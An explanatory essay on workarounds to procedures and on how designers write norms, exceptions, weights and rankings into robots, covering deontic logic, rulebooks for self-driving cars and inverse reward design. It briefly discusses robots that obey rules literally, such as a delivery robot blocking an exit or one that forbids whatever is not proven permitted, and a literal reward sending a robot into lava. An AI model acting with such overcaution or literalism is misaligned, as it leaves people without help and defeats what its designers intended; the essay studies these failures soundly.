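Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a case from a hospital introducing its first barcode system. The label on a drug was smudged and wouldn't scan, so the nurse copied and pasted the label from the computer system that held the doctors' orders. The patient needed the drug, so this must have seemed sensible.

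But when the nurse copied the label from the order, the scan no longer gave any protection. It is meant to check the doctor's order against an independent label on the packet, and now the scanner was comparing the order with itself. It would have reported a match whatever the packet contained, and the record would have shown a properly scanned dose.

On Flight 1549, the captain changed the order of the steps but kept the benefit of the one that mattered. The nurse still did the required scan, but it lost its benefit because she scanned a copied label. She probably knew the scan was there to prevent mix-ups, but she needed evidence that this packet held the right drug, and the copied label could not provide it.

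The problem also seems hard to get rid of. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues that found barcode problems still widespread thirteen years after Koppel and colleagues catalogued them.

### How departures become normal

Most workarounds do no visible harm, which makes them hard to correct. In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how departures from rules come to seem normal, a process now known as the normalisation of deviance. As Dekker explains it, each small departure that succeeds sets a new norm, and the next departure is only a small step from that norm. People inside the organisation do not see themselves as breaking rules, because they are doing what their colleagues do and expect.

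Dekker lists several conditions that encourage this drift. Rules written for the worst case do not match most working days, when there is time to recover from a mistake. Managers can easily measure punctuality or customer satisfaction, but it is much harder to measure how much safety people have given up to achieve them. People also tend to treat past success as a guarantee of future safety.

Personal experience can mislead people about whether a check is safe to skip. Suppose, as an invented example, that a barcode check catches a wrong drug once in every 1,000 doses. A nurse who skips the check 200 times has about an 82% chance of never giving a wrong drug, so she will probably conclude from experience that skipping it is safe. If 20 nurses on her ward do the same, they skip 4,000 checks and can expect about four errors. The danger might show up in the ward's records, but no single nurse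 is likely to see it.

Vaughan's argument may also apply to the petrochemical plant, where operators explained some of their departures from procedure by saying that everyone did the job that way. Ashraf and colleagues treat these routine habits as practical knowledge that the written procedure lacks, and some of them surely are. But people inside a drifting organisation would describe their habits in the same words. Watching operators complete their tasks can't distinguish practical knowledge from drift. That requires working out what each skipped or altered step was protecting against and whether anything else now provides that protection.

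This is especially difficult for a robot that learns norms by watching people, because it would learn the ward's drift along with its skill. A robot that fetched drugs on the invented ward might conclude from hundreds of examples that nurses scan only when they have time.

### Two ways to fail

A team can fail to adapt when it should, or it can adapt and make things worse. Dekker calls this a double bind, because people must choose before they know which error they are about to make. If things end badly, others blame them for inflexibility if they followed the procedure, or for breaking the rules if they didn't. Shattuck and Woods report that researchers had found both errors in nuclear power plants in the 1980s, and that Shattuck's company commanders made both. Some kept to a mission that no longer served the battalion, and one ordered a move that would have exposed his company.

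Dekker's main example is the crash of a passenger jet near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew smelled burning and then saw smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread until the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died.

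The case illustrates the crew's dilemma, but it does not prove that the faster descent the co-pilot wanted would have saved them. Dekker stresses that the crew could not tell how bad the fire was, how much time they had or whether they could land with a full load of fuel. His evidence about the pilots' disagreement also comes from a newspaper article.

His second example is the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, in the United States, where the firefighters who died were those who followed their organisation's rule to carry their tools everywhere.

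Organisations tend to respond to accidents by adding rules. After US fighter jets shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters in Europe issued a set of new rules several inches thick. Dekker argues that pressure to comply can make people more likely to follow a procedure when they should depart from it. People who fear punishment for departing from a procedure will wait for stronger evidence that they need to, and an emergency may not leave time to gather it.

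Just telling people to use their judgement leads to more adaptations that fail. Dekker wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure, and to train people to judge when and how to adapt. For example, one airline researcher noticed that busy pilots drop some tasks before others, and proposed teaching them which tasks to drop. Dekker admitted that it was still an open question how to teach this kind of judgement in general.

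*Does accepting that there is a gap between "work-as-imagined" vs "work-as-done"*, from the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri, accepts that the gap always exists but denies that it excuses breaking the rules. It holds that workers should follow the rules and speak up if they can't. This is good advice for a mechanic who lacks a tool that a procedure calls for. It would have been little help, though, to the crew of Flight 1549, who were in touch with air traffic control but had no time to discuss a checklist that did not fit their situation.

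FonCSI, a French foundation concerned with industrial safety, distinguishes rule-based safety, which relies on careful design and compliance, from managed safety, which relies on experts who can handle the unexpected. Experience on aircraft carriers suggests that managed safety can achieve a lot. Dekker cites research from the 1980s which found that crews had written down little of how they handled new and heavier aircraft, yet carriers had a remarkable safety record. However, their crews practised together constantly, which few hospitals could match.

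### Working to rule

In a work-to-rule protest, workers in a labour dispute keep doing their jobs but follow every rule exactly, and the work slows down or stops. Dekker takes these protests as evidence that it can be impossible to follow all the rules and still get the job done, which would mean that departures from procedure are not merely bad habits.

Aircraft mechanics may have less than half an hour to work on an aircraft with many faults, and they may be far from the base where the right parts and tools are kept. They improvise and pass their methods on to one another, sometimes in unofficial notes. When a mechanic signs off a job, her supervisor takes the signature to mean that she followed the procedures, but she means that she got the job done despite the obstacles. Managers value this ability but don't acknowledge the improvising behind it, so mechanics can protest simply by no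 longer improvising.

These protests show that literal compliance can halt an organisation, but not that it usually would. The workers want to cause disruption and know their rulebook well, so they can choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, much as the children found loopholes in their parents' instructions. Managers cannot easily discipline them, because they have broken no rules.

A robot that always follows the letter of its rules is, in effect, working to rule. People around it may make up for this without anyone noticing. If porters routinely wheel beds around a stopped delivery robot or hold a door for it, the hospital's records will show that the robot follows its rules and completes its deliveries. The hospital might not discover how much the robot relies on the porters until they are too busy to help.

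### When adapting went well

In these cases, adapting tended to go well when people knew the purpose of what they were doing and the situation they were in, had the skill to carry out the change, and worked with colleagues who could follow it.

| Condition | Where people had it | Where they lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A known purpose | Both pilots of Flight 1549 knew that saving the people on board came before finishing the checklist | Most unsuccessful company commanders never referred to the statement of intent |
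| Knowledge of the situation | The pilots knew that they were too low to gain speed by diving | The nurse with the copied label had no check on what was in the packet |
| Skill | The captain drew on experience to choose a flap setting | One company commander ordered a move that he had no time to complete |
| Colleagues who could follow the change | The pilots divided the flying and the checklist between them | An Israeli brigade stood by while two others fought |

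The list is only a rough guide. It comes from a handful of cases, and everyone who explained the aviation cases already knew how they had ended. Nobody has compared a large number of adaptations with and without each condition. Flight 1549 did not fully meet the second condition, because the pilots did not know that their engines could not be restarted.

The conditions also depend on one another. Knowing the purpose of a barcode check does not help a nurse who cannot tell what is in the packet, and a skilled commander can still cause trouble if the companies beside him do not know he has changed his plan. Skill in particular is something teams have to develop before the emergency. The pilots could divide their tasks within seconds because they had trained for years in the same roles, but few porters will have rehearsed an evacuation with a delivery robot in the corridor.

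## Writing exceptions and priorities into a robot

Pilots and nurses learn in training which steps of a procedure they can set aside when necessary. A robot's designers can write some of that knowledge into its software as explicit norms, with exceptions and an order of importance. The software then uses those norms and the sensor data to determine what the robot must, may or must not do.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

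Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duties. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, Olson (2025) starts from three operators, which classify an action as obligatory, impermissible (forbidden) or optional (neither obligatory nor forbidden). An action is permissible as long as it is not forbidden, so every obligatory action is also permissible.

The usual definition of these operators uses possible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be. Only some of these worlds are morally acceptable. An action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, forbidden if it happens in none, and permissible if it happens in at least one. Since most norms apply only in certain conditions, Olson writes each with a behaviour and a context, as in Obl(stop, person within one metre). The obligation takes effect when the context is true.

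These definitions determine what a robot can infer from a norm. A robot that must pull over to the wall must move, because pulling over is a kind of moving. An obligation to perform a specific action therefore implies an obligation to perform the more general one. Prohibiting a general action, however, also prohibits every specific form of it, so a robot that must not move must not creep towards the wall either. This is partly why the corridor robot's stop rule is so obstructive in an evacuation, where that movement would help.

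Standard deontic logic fails when norms conflict, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) explain in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. Suppose a robot must stay still and must also clear the exit it is standing in. The logic combines these duties into a duty to do both, which is impossible. In classical logic an impossible statement implies every other statement, and in standard deontic logic a duty extends to whatever it implies, so the robot has a duty to do anything at all, including ramming the door. Logicians call this normative explosion. A robot that works among people will often face conflicting norms, so it needs a logic in which a conflict does not make everything a duty, and a way to decide which norm takes priority.

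### A red light and a police officer

A defeasible rule holds by default and gives way when a stated exception or a stronger rule applies. Suppose a driverless car has three rules, in rising order of rank:

1. If the light is red, the car must stop.
2. If a police officer waves the car on, it may go.
3. If someone is in the crossing, the car must stop.

The software finds every rule whose condition matches the facts. It accepts the conclusion of the highest-ranked rule, then works down the list, adding each conclusion only if it is consistent with those already accepted. "May go" here means that stopping is not obligatory, so it contradicts "must stop".

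| What the car has detected | Rules that apply | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A red light | 1 | Nothing outranks rule 1, so the car must stop |
| A red light and an officer waving | 1 and 2 | The car accepts "may go" from rule 2, which blocks rule 1 |
| A red light, an officer waving and a child in the crossing | 1, 2 and 3 | The car accepts "must stop" from rule 3, which blocks rule 2 |

In ordinary deduction, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Here the car withdraws "must stop" when it detects the officer and restores it when it detects the child. Olson builds on Raymond Reiter's default logic, which allows conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. Each of its rules has a condition, a conclusion and a list of assumptions that nothing known may contradict. The textbook example is that a bird can fly unless something shows it is a penguin.

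The ranking is necessary because, without it, the car at the red light could reach either of two consistent sets of conclusions, one with "must stop" and one with "may go", depending on which rule it applied first. A cautious program would accept only what appears in both sets, so it would draw no conclusion about stopping.

With default reasoning, the car also does not have to prove that no officer is present before it obeys the light. But if the cameras miss an officer, the car reasons as if none were there. It then stops at the red light and blocks whatever the officer was trying to clear, even though its designers foresaw the situation and wrote the exception for it.

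### Which instruction should win?

People who give instructions to a robot seldom rank them. Programs that resolve conflicts between norms often borrow maxims from law, preferring the more specific norm, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) combined deontic logic with defeasible rules and offered a proof that the resulting calculus resolves such conflicts. They also called one common strategy a red herring. Olson's thesis corrects some of the rules and makes clear that this strategy is preferring the more specific norm.

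The instructions "You must cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional" do not conflict, although the second looks like a specific exception to the first. The duty to cook can be met in many ways, and it never required helping in the morning. Olson works through the possible pairings of obligation, prohibition and option and concludes that when two statements do conflict, the later one takes precedence. If a friend says "Do not cook vegetables" and later "You must help me cook vegetables", the robot should help her with the vegetables, but it still may not cook peppers by itself.

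These proofs assume that the speaker never makes two inconsistent statements at the same moment, that the robot has already translated her sentences into logic, and that it has facts such as that cooking peppers is cooking vegetables. Olson also warns that checking for later exceptions can mean searching an infinite list, so a working program has to simplify. The calculus tracks only one speaker at a time. Preferring the latest statement makes sense when one person changes her mind, but in a hospital it would let a visitor overrule the ward manager by speaking last.

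Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, turned these ideas into rules for a program that checks each plan before carrying it out. In their example, a woman called Karli tells a software agent that it may share her medical records, and then that it must not tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. When her daughter asks about Karli's health records, the agent infers that answering counts as sharing them, finds no prohibition that covers it, and answers. Her husband then asks whether she takes a particular medicine. The permission covers this request too, but the agent refuses because the narrower prohibition also applies.

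Under these rules, a prohibition that covers everything a permission allowed overrides it only if Karli stated the prohibition later. A prohibition that covers only part of what she allowed overrides the permission for that part, whichever came first. So a general "you may share my records" does not lift an earlier ban on telling her husband about her prescriptions. She has to lift that ban specifically, which seems right for secrets.

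The agent also treats as forbidden anything it cannot prove to be permitted. Olson and colleagues chose this default for safety, and it suits medical records because withholding information is usually harmless. It works badly for robots, since a delivery robot blocking a fire exit will stay there if no rule permits it to move. The paper gives a worked example but reports no experiment, and its rules do not yet cover how obligations interact with optional actions.

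### Exceptions for a care robot

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) describe how designers and the people affected could write exceptions together. They call an exception a "defeater" and give every rule the form "when A then B unless C". Their example is a home robot whose user refuses a medicine. The robot can respect the refusal, which may harm the user, or override it to prevent that harm.

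| Medicine | Default | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Critical to health, such as insulin | Administer it and call for support immediately | If the need is less urgent, the robot has two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Do not administer it, and count the refusal | After ten refusals in a row, call for support and restart the count |

Doctors, carers and patients are supposed to decide beforehand whether health or autonomy matters more, ideally as if they did not know whether they would be the patient. Townsend and colleagues translate the resulting rules into SLEEC, a programming language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. The robot only detects which case it is in and carries out the matching rule.

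Translating the English rules into code changes them slightly. In English, a critical medicine of "moderate" or "low" urgency can wait two hours. In the code, that exception applies only when urgency is below medium, so a critical medicine of medium urgency keeps the default one-minute deadline. The English rule also has the robot stand off for two hours before acting, while the code requires it to act within two hours. A reader can find both errors in a few minutes because the rules are short and written out. The same errors would be much harder to spot in behaviour that a robot had learned from data. But specialists made both errors in a four-rule example, and a working robot would need far more rules.

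The method depends on the views of the people affected, but Townsend and colleagues leave collecting those views to future work. They wrote the rules themselves as an illustration and did not try them with robots or patients. Some people, if consulted, might well reject the first rule, since it has a robot give medicine to someone who has refused it. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that ranking harm above autonomy could be wrong when the harm is slight and the intrusion is serious. They also say that their framework does not guarantee that every defeater has been found, though new ones can be added to it.

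### Weights and the vacuum-cleaning robot

Rankings and defeaters determine which norm wins, but they do little to determine how badly or for how long the robot breaks the losing norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method deals with both by giving each norm a number. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, "G roomsClean" means that the rooms are clean at all future times, and other operators mean "at some future time", "at the next step" and "until". Their simulated robot cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them, and it has up to four norms.

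| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The planner uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads to each next state. The probabilities allow for chance events, such as the person walking into the other room. At every step, the planner chooses a physical action and marks each norm as kept or suspended. Suspending a norm for one step adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties shrink by 1% for each step further into the future, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty. It therefore tends to suspend norms with low weights, and to do so as briefly as it can.

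When cleaning is its only norm, the robot cannot fully succeed, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would suspend it permanently.

In the second scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans it.

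The third scenario replaces the puddle with broken glass, which would damage the robot and injure the person if they entered the room. The person has a 12.5% chance of entering at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up has a cost of 200, so the robot does this despite the damage to itself.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who can then enter the room safely but may be on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the robot takes one step to get there and the call has an 80% chance of still going on. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 100. The total, 103.96, is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

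All four outcomes look fairly sensible. The planner derived the exception "interrupt a phone call if there is broken glass next door" from general norms, which is an advantage over writing each exception by hand.

The last result depends on the discount rate, though. A permanently dirty floor carries a penalty of 100 at the 1% discount. If the discount were half a percent, that penalty would be 200, the warning plan would total 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced the discount to keep the sums finite, and they concede that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less at all.

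The weights also commit the robot to trade-offs that its designers may never have considered. A 0.5% chance of injuring someone counts for 40,000 × 0.005 = 200, the same as damage to the robot. At any lower risk to the person, the robot would generally protect itself. Hospital staff who saw only the four weights might assume that human safety always came first.

Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the work as a proof of concept. Designers have to supply the norms, the weights and an accurate model of how the world responds to each action. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm can be kept or suspended at each step, so four norms allow 16 combinations and 20 norms allow more than a million.

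### Rulebooks for automated driving

Designers who do not want a robot to trade small risks to a person against a dent in itself can rank the norms instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In their system, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

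Scores like these still guide the car when it cannot comply fully. If a rule were scored only as "broken" or "not broken", a car that must hit something would get the same score whether or not it braked. Censi and colleagues go further and rule out no outcome, because every option may be bad and the car must still take the least bad one.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When the ranking is complete, outcomes are compared on the top rule first, then on the second if they tie, and so on.

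Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the road and four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Censi and colleagues put "do not get blocked" at the top and "keep the path short" at the bottom. The lane rule and the clearance rule go in between, with neither above the other. Under this ordering, path A is worse than the others, and C beats D because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank B, which squeezes past inside the lane, against C, which crosses the line. If the designers later put the lane rule above the clearance rule, the car takes B, and if they do the reverse, it takes C. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a strength because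 regulators could fix the priorities they care about and leave the rest to manufacturers.

The same method lets a car cross a double solid line to avoid a collision, if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line and there is no oncoming traffic. The designers can justify this exception in one sentence.

A complete ranking can also give harsh results. In another example, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane. The rulebook puts a higher priority on avoiding collisions that are the car's fault than on avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Applied strictly, this ranking would have the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight scrape that was its own fault.

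Another limitation of rulebooks is that adding an exception can have side effects. Censi and colleagues prove that certain changes, such as adding a rule at the very bottom, preserve every strict preference the rulebook already expresses. But a rule that designers write after an accident usually belongs near the top. Cruise, for instance, needed a rule against moving off when someone might be under the car, and that rule had to outrank clearing the lane. Inserting a rule there can change the car's choices in situations unrelated to the accident, so the designers have to check everything below it again.

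The paper supports this with proofs and simplified examples. In one example, a collision was unavoidable, and the planner chose a different path when the ranking of the rules changed. This shows that the rulebook controls the car as intended, but not that any particular ranking is right. The paper does not report how the company's cars performed in traffic.

### Waiting or moving in the corridor

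The delivery robot in the evacuation illustrates the difference between weights and rankings. Suppose its designers have given it a second norm, to keep exits clear. It can either wait, which blocks the exit for 10 seconds, or move to the wall, which breaks the one-metre rule for 4 seconds. The penalty is 3 points per second for blocking the exit and 5 points per second for breaking the one-metre rule. All these numbers are invented.

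| | Wait | Move aside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit blocked | 10 seconds | 0 seconds | |
| Distance rule broken | 0 seconds | 4 seconds | |
| Weighted cost | 10 × 3 = 30 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Move aside |
| Strict ranking, distance rule on top | Top rule kept | Top rule broken | Wait |
| Strict ranking, exit rule on top | Top rule broken | Top rule kept | Move aside |

The weighted robot treats each second too close to a person as worse than each second in the exit, but it still moves because it compares the weighted totals. Under a strict ranking with the distance rule on top, the times make no difference, so the robot would wait in the exit for an hour rather than spend half a second within a metre of anyone.

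The weighted choice depends on the robot's forecasts. If moving aside took 7 seconds because of the crowd, the penalty for moving would be 35 and the robot would wait. It would also wait if it expected the corridor to clear in 6 seconds, because the penalty for waiting would be 18. In an evacuation nobody knows how long the corridor will take to clear, and a robot that always expected the crowd to thin out within 6 seconds would never move aside.

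The weights are a bigger worry. Somebody had to choose 3 points a second, probably while thinking about ordinary days, when a robot in a doorway is a nuisance. At 1 point a second, which is just as reasonable for a nuisance, the penalty for waiting would be 10 points and the robot would stay in the exit during a fire. A fixed penalty per second is also the same for the sixtieth second as for the first, and the same whether one person or thirty are stuck behind the robot. Designers can set a higher weight for fires, but that is another exception, and it works only if the robot can tell that there is a fire.

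A strict ranking avoids this kind of error because it ignores amounts, but for the same reason it can require something absurd. The two methods can be combined. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into one weighted sum. Kasenberg and Scheutz first describe weights as a way to choose among norms of equal priority, although their vacuum robot uses weights alone. The hospital could rank "do not crush anyone" above everything else and weigh distance against blocked exits below it. Delays to many people would then never add up to a reason to crush somebody, and the robot could still edge towards the wall.

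### Limits on what a robot may try

Explicit norms can also constrain a robot that learns its task by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Such a robot normally breaks norms while it learns, because it has to do the wrong thing to discover the penalty. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little take the constraints from demonstrations. The robot treats an action as obligatory if every demonstrator takes it in a given state, and as permitted if only some do. It treats all other actions as forbidden until there is evidence otherwise.

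They tested this in a simulated supermarket where the learner had to find the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, it derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had a choice. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An unconstrained learner, which the simulation penalised for each violation, needed about 1,500 practice runs to perform well. Another unconstrained learner, which attempted a whole shopping trip, could commit more than 50 violations in one early run.

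The comparison somewhat overstates the constrained learner's advantage. Its demonstrator was a program that had already trained for 2,500 runs with those same penalties, so the trial and error had taken place beforehand. The learner's clean record also follows almost automatically from the design, since it could only repeat what a well-behaved demonstrator had done, in a world where every action had its expected result. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the most efficient one. For example, a shopper may usually take a certain route to the baskets because it is efficient, not because a norm requires it.

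The method has most trouble with states that no demonstrator visited. The learner marks them as forbidden but has no information about how to leave them. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it reached a familiar state, fall back on more general norms such as having to pay before leaving, or consult a common-sense database or a large pretrained model. They have not tested any of these. An unforeseen circumstance is very likely to be such a state, so the method is least reliable where a robot in an evacuation would need it.

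### The norm that nobody wrote

The best argument for writing norms down is that people can check them and the robot can cite them. Scheutz and Little point out that a learner with only rewards cannot represent a conflict between norms, so it cannot really explain how it resolved one. The corridor robot could report that it moved because it would have lost 30 points for blocking the exit and lost only 20 for moving. A nurse would probably want to know why the robot loses 3 points for each second in the exit, and only the designers can answer that. If the norms were ranked, the robot could give her a better reason, that keeping exits clear comes before keeping a metre away. Either way, the hospital knows which line to change after a mistake.

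A robot's justification for an action can be logically valid but based on a false belief. The Cruise car followed its protocol for a side collision although the woman was in front of it. Even a perfect logic for handling exceptions would have produced the same result from that error. The proofs and planners in this section all start from facts that someone has already put into symbols, such as "officer waving" or "medicine critical".

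Weights and rankings reduce the number of exceptions that designers have to write, since a few general norms can settle many cases that nobody listed, as with the phone call and the broken glass. But the method works only if the software already contains a norm on each side of the question. If the corridor robot's designers had never thought of exits, waiting would carry no penalty and moving aside would still carry a penalty of 20 points. The robot would detect no conflict, stay where it was and record full compliance with its norms.

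## Inferring what a rule is for

A robot whose designers forgot to write a norm about exits might still do the right thing in an evacuation if it could work out why it has a stop rule. If the rule is meant to prevent injuries, blocking a crowd's escape from a fire defeats that purpose. Researchers have looked for such unstated purposes in how people behave, in the instruction itself, and in language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of human writing.

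### Learning from what people do

In reinforcement learning, designers usually supply the reward function, a formula that scores what happens. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot instead watches people, estimates the reward function they seem to be following, and then follows it too. After a month of watching hospital porters, it might conclude that they care about keeping clear of patients and not leaving beds in doorways. Supporters like this approach because people follow too many norms for anyone to program by hand.

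Arnold and Scheutz object that behaviour alone does not show which norms guide it. The same observation can fit a norm or a quite different explanation, as with these invented porters.

| What the robot sees | A norm that would explain it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Porters always take the east lift | The hospital requires it | The east lift is faster |
| Porters never cut through the chapel | The hospital forbids it | The chapel is out of their way |
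| A porter wedges a fire door open | The hospital allows it | He broke a rule and nobody noticed |

A robot that fails to take the most efficient action wastes some time, but one that fails to meet an obligation may break the law. In situations it has watched many times, a robot that learns from people's behaviour arguably does not need to know whether an action is obligatory or just efficient, as long as it acts as they do.

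Arnold and Scheutz answer that the robot also has to act in situations it has never observed. They return to the distracted pedestrian about to step in front of a truck. The robot may have seen people push one another elsewhere, but not at a crossing like this one, where pushing is normally wrong. It will push her out of the way only if its learned reward accounts for the injury she would otherwise suffer, and they think a reward learned from behaviour typically won't. Designers could add a reward for this case, but the robot might then push an actor out of the way while a crew films the same scene.

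The thought experiment is strongest as an objection to a robot that has learned to value particular actions in particular surroundings. A robot that had learned to value people staying unhurt could work out that pushing her would help. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot could learn this value from observation, because it is unclear how long a chain of consequences the reward would have to cover.

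They are also sceptical of learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's possible responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They ask how many comparisons a model would need to learn what "wait for your turn" or "show her some respect" requires, and whether 1,000 would be enough. A comparison teaches the model little when both actions are bad or when the people comparing them disagree.

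Other researchers have tried to infer rules rather than rewards from behaviour, as Scheutz and Little did with their supermarket learner. People can read and correct a rule like "take this aisle to the baskets" more easily than a table of scores. The learner could still mistake a convenient route for a required one, but the mistake is easier to find when the result is written as a rule.

### Four steps from a situation to an action

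Arnold and Scheutz propose that robots learn norms explicitly, in four steps that may overlap. They illustrate this with a stranger who asks for directions.

1. The robot learns which situations belong to the same context. People ask for directions in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone. These situations look nothing alike, but in each of them one person wants to know the way and another may be able to help.
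2. It learns the norms for that context in an explicit form. Someone who knows the way ought to explain it, unless there is a good reason not to, such as that the person asking is a robber on the run.
3. It learns which of the applicable norms to follow when it cannot follow them all. In an emergency, sending one more person towards a crowded exit might make the crush worse, so the robot may do better to wait before answering.
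4. Among the actions that the chosen norms allow, it learns which ones best achieve its goal.

Existing methods, including reinforcement learning, can handle the fourth step. Arnold and Scheutz describe the first three as open research problems, though Kasenberg and Scheutz have done some early work on the second. The proposal is therefore more a list of open problems than a working method.

The first step looks particularly hard in the corridor. A fire, a gas leak and a burst pipe produce quite different sensor readings, but a robot has to recognise that people need to get out in all three cases. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the robot could start with a detailed description of one case and drop details as it meets others. It could also ask someone what counts as an evacuation and learn the context from that single definition, which would be quicker if the definition were good.

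### Treating the instruction as evidence

An instruction is also evidence of what its author wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to travel over ground that she expects to be mostly grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and for keeping off the grass where possible. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never mentioned, so a robot that takes her reward literally drives into it.

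The robot could avoid this by considering where Alice tested her reward. The test ground had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't tell from her choice of reward whether she minds it driving through lava. It can learn a lot about her preferences on grass, because the test ground had grass and a different reward would have sent the robot across it.

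To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to state rewards that lead to good results in the situations they have in mind. Let *w* be what Alice truly wants, *s* the reward she states and *M* the environment she designed it for. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that she states *s* is

P(*s* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and V is how much Alice would value, by her true wishes, the behaviour that *s* produces in *M*. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot knows *s* and wants to find *w*, so it applies Bayes' rule:

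P(*w* | *s*, *M*) ∝ P(*s* | *w*, *M*) × P(*w*)

The last term is how likely the robot thought each possible wish was before it received the reward.

A small invented example, with β set to 1, illustrates the formula. On Alice's test ground, the robot can take a dirt path of six steps or a shortcut of four, two of which are on grass. Every step subtracts one point, and if Alice minds the grass, each step on it subtracts two more. The robot starts with equal probabilities for her minding and not minding it. She can tell the robot to avoid grass, which sends it along the dirt path, or to ignore grass, which sends it along the shortcut.

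| What Alice truly wants | Value of the dirt path | Value of the shortcut | Chance that she says "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and unharmed grass | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| Speed only | −6 | −4 | 12% |

When Alice says "avoid grass", the robot becomes 88% sure that she minds about grass, since e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.88. Suppose the robot also began with a 50% belief that crossing lava would lose her 100 points. Neither route had any lava, so her instruction was equally likely whether or not that belief was true, and the belief stays at 50%.

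Now the robot faces a four-step route with one step on lava and a seven-step route around it. A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, because that saves three points. A robot that is still unsure whether the literal reading is right expects to lose 54 points on average by crossing and 7 by going round, so it goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid of grass, dirt, lava and targets, with a planner that avoids risks. They report that a robot using the method did substantially better than one that took the reward literally. In the harder versions, the simulated designer had built no lava detector, and the robot had to notice from raw sensor features that something was unfamiliar. The exact calculation requires predicting how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have stated, so they used approximations even in this small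 world.

The same reasoning would correct the corridor robot's worst mistake. On the ordinary days the hospital had in mind, nobody needed the exit in a hurry, so "stop within one metre" would have worked equally well whether or not the hospital cared about blocked exits. A robot that understood this would not treat the missing norm as permission to block the exit. Aristotle required a judge to know what the rule-makers would have added, but the robot only has to recognise that the rule gives no information about exits in an evacuation.

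Knowing that it is in doubt would not tell the robot what to do, however. The lava robot could fall back on a familiar path, but the designers considered neither standing in the exit nor moving through the crowd during an evacuation, so caution does not clearly favour either. A robot can also be too cautious, and might refuse to cross a new kind of floor in the hospital.

The method also assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind. Hospitals seldom record this, although they could easily add a line such as "written for normal traffic, with no alarm sounding" beneath a rule.

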